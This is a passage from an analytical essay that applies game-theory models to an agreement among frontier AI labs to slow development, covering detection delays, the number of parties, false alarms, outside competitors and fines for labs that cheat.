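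The American labs' lead of roughly six months has not been decisive so far, but it could be if AI begins to automate most research. Neither model includes an agreement that evidence could help enforce, so we can't conclude from them that verification does more harm than good. They are still a reason for a shared evaluator to report only whether each lab has complied, because reporting more could reveal that the race is close.

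Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh deal more directly with enforcement. In one of them, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms push a dangerous technology forward until each stops for good. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a definite limit. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, and the last firm left prefers to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining.

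Faster detection can also delay stopping. Because it now loses little by waiting, a firm may keep going until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms do this, both keep going for longer. Trust also matters, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. The paper's results on trust cover only two firms, but the problem probably grows with the number of firms. If a lab is 95% sure that each of five rivals will stop, and treats their decisions as independent, it can be only 77% sure that all five will.

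*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can slow down without stopping. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. Two firms can each keep pace with safety research or race, but each sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. If the danger is low, they race regardless of the delay. If it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium at any delay. If the danger is intermediate, keeping pace is an equilibrium only when the delay is below a certain limit, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead it can keep.

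That limit depends heavily on the danger. If the risk of disaster is constant once AI gets ahead of safety, and profits, discounting and safety progress have the values used in one of the paper's examples, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 in the model's units makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Labs that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much monitoring they need. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

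### The labs at today's frontier

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace. An agreement among four equal labs would have to catch a cheat within 9.4 months at a δ of 0.97. Adding Meta would shorten that to 7.3 months. It would also raise the yearly chance of a false alarm from 62% to 70%, if each lab has a 2% chance of triggering one each month.

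These labs aren't equal. If each one's share of the prize matched its share of the five labs' computing power at the end of 2025, the others would have 11 months to catch OpenAI defecting but only 3.5 months to catch SpaceXAI. Computing power is a crude stand-in for future profit, and a lab whose parent company has other businesses may have more to lose than its share of the prize.

Developers outside the agreement are a bigger problem. Berkowitz found no similar change of mind in China, and quoted Amodei's view that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Suppose an outsider has a one-in-six chance each month of catching up and making the agreement pointless, which would take six months on average. That lowers δ from 0.97 to 0.81, and five labs would have to catch a cheat within about one month instead of 7.3. If the labs only slowed to half speed, the outsider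 might take twice as long to catch up, and the labs would have nearly two months to catch a cheat.

Many of the Chinese models that Axios described as closing the gap are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Evaluators can test these models without the developers' permission, which makes the outsiders' progress easy to measure. But nobody can recall a model after its release. A cheating member could also start from an open-weight model and secretly improve it, which would take much less computing power than training one from scratch. A limit on new pre-training runs would not cover this.

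If three Chinese developers joined the five American labs as equal members, the longest tolerable lag would be 4.4 months, and the yearly chance of a false alarm would be 86%. That is worse than for five labs with no outside competition, but much better than the single month those five would have if outsiders were about to overtake them. By this reasoning, it is worth admitting a competitor that can catch up, as long as monitors can see inside it as well as they can see inside the others, which they currently can't.

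Governments could reduce the number of parties. If the United States and China each answered for the labs on its own territory, an agreement among eight labs would become an agreement between two parties, for which the figure is 23 months at the same δ. Each government would have to police its own labs, but it could use subpoenas and fines to do so. But a government might help one of its labs cheat.

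### Punishing one lab or ending the agreement

The group-size formula assumes that the other labs go back to racing if one cheats. This response needs no court or auditor, and it works even if nobody knows which lab cheated. But it also punishes every honest lab, and a larger group has more of them.

Under collective punishment, every lab loses from each false alarm. Suppose each alarm sets off two months of racing, which lowers every lab's payoff by 2 a month, as in the earlier example. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per lab per month, three labs would lose about 0.24 each per month on average, and six would lose about 0.48, or 16% of the 3 they earn from restraint. If each alarm instead lowered only the accused lab's payoff by the same amount, the average loss would be 0.08 for any number of labs. The total loss across all labs therefore grows with the square of the group's size under collective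 punishment, but only in proportion to it under targeted punishment.

A targeted penalty has to be large enough to deter. Suppose a cheat takes the whole prize for L months, then pays a fine F and returns to the agreement, which continues. Cheating does not pay if:

F ≥ (1 − 1/n)(δ^(−L) − 1)/(1 − δ)

With a lag of three months and a δ of 0.97, the fine must equal 1.6 months of the whole industry's profit for two labs and 2.9 months for ten. Each of the ten labs earns only a tenth of that profit, so the fine would equal 29 months of its own normal profit, compared with about three months for a lab in the group of two. A small lab might go bankrupt before paying that much, so members would need to pay deposits in advance or face another penalty, such as losing their chips.

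A fine is also useless if the cheating lab refuses to pay and continues its project. The other labs would then be holding back while their rival kept the whole gain, so they need a way to stop the project. If supply contracts and competition law allow it, they could ask cloud companies and chipmakers to cut off a member that an evaluator has found in breach. Otherwise, only a government could force the lab to stop. The labs still need the threat to end the agreement as a last resort, because it is the only punishment they can carry out by themselves.

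Labs that share the fines profit from accusing one another, and in a group of six, five could vote to fine the sixth. The members should therefore leave the verdict to the evaluator and pay fines into a fund for monitoring. The fund would also cover some of the costs that each lab would rather leave to the others.
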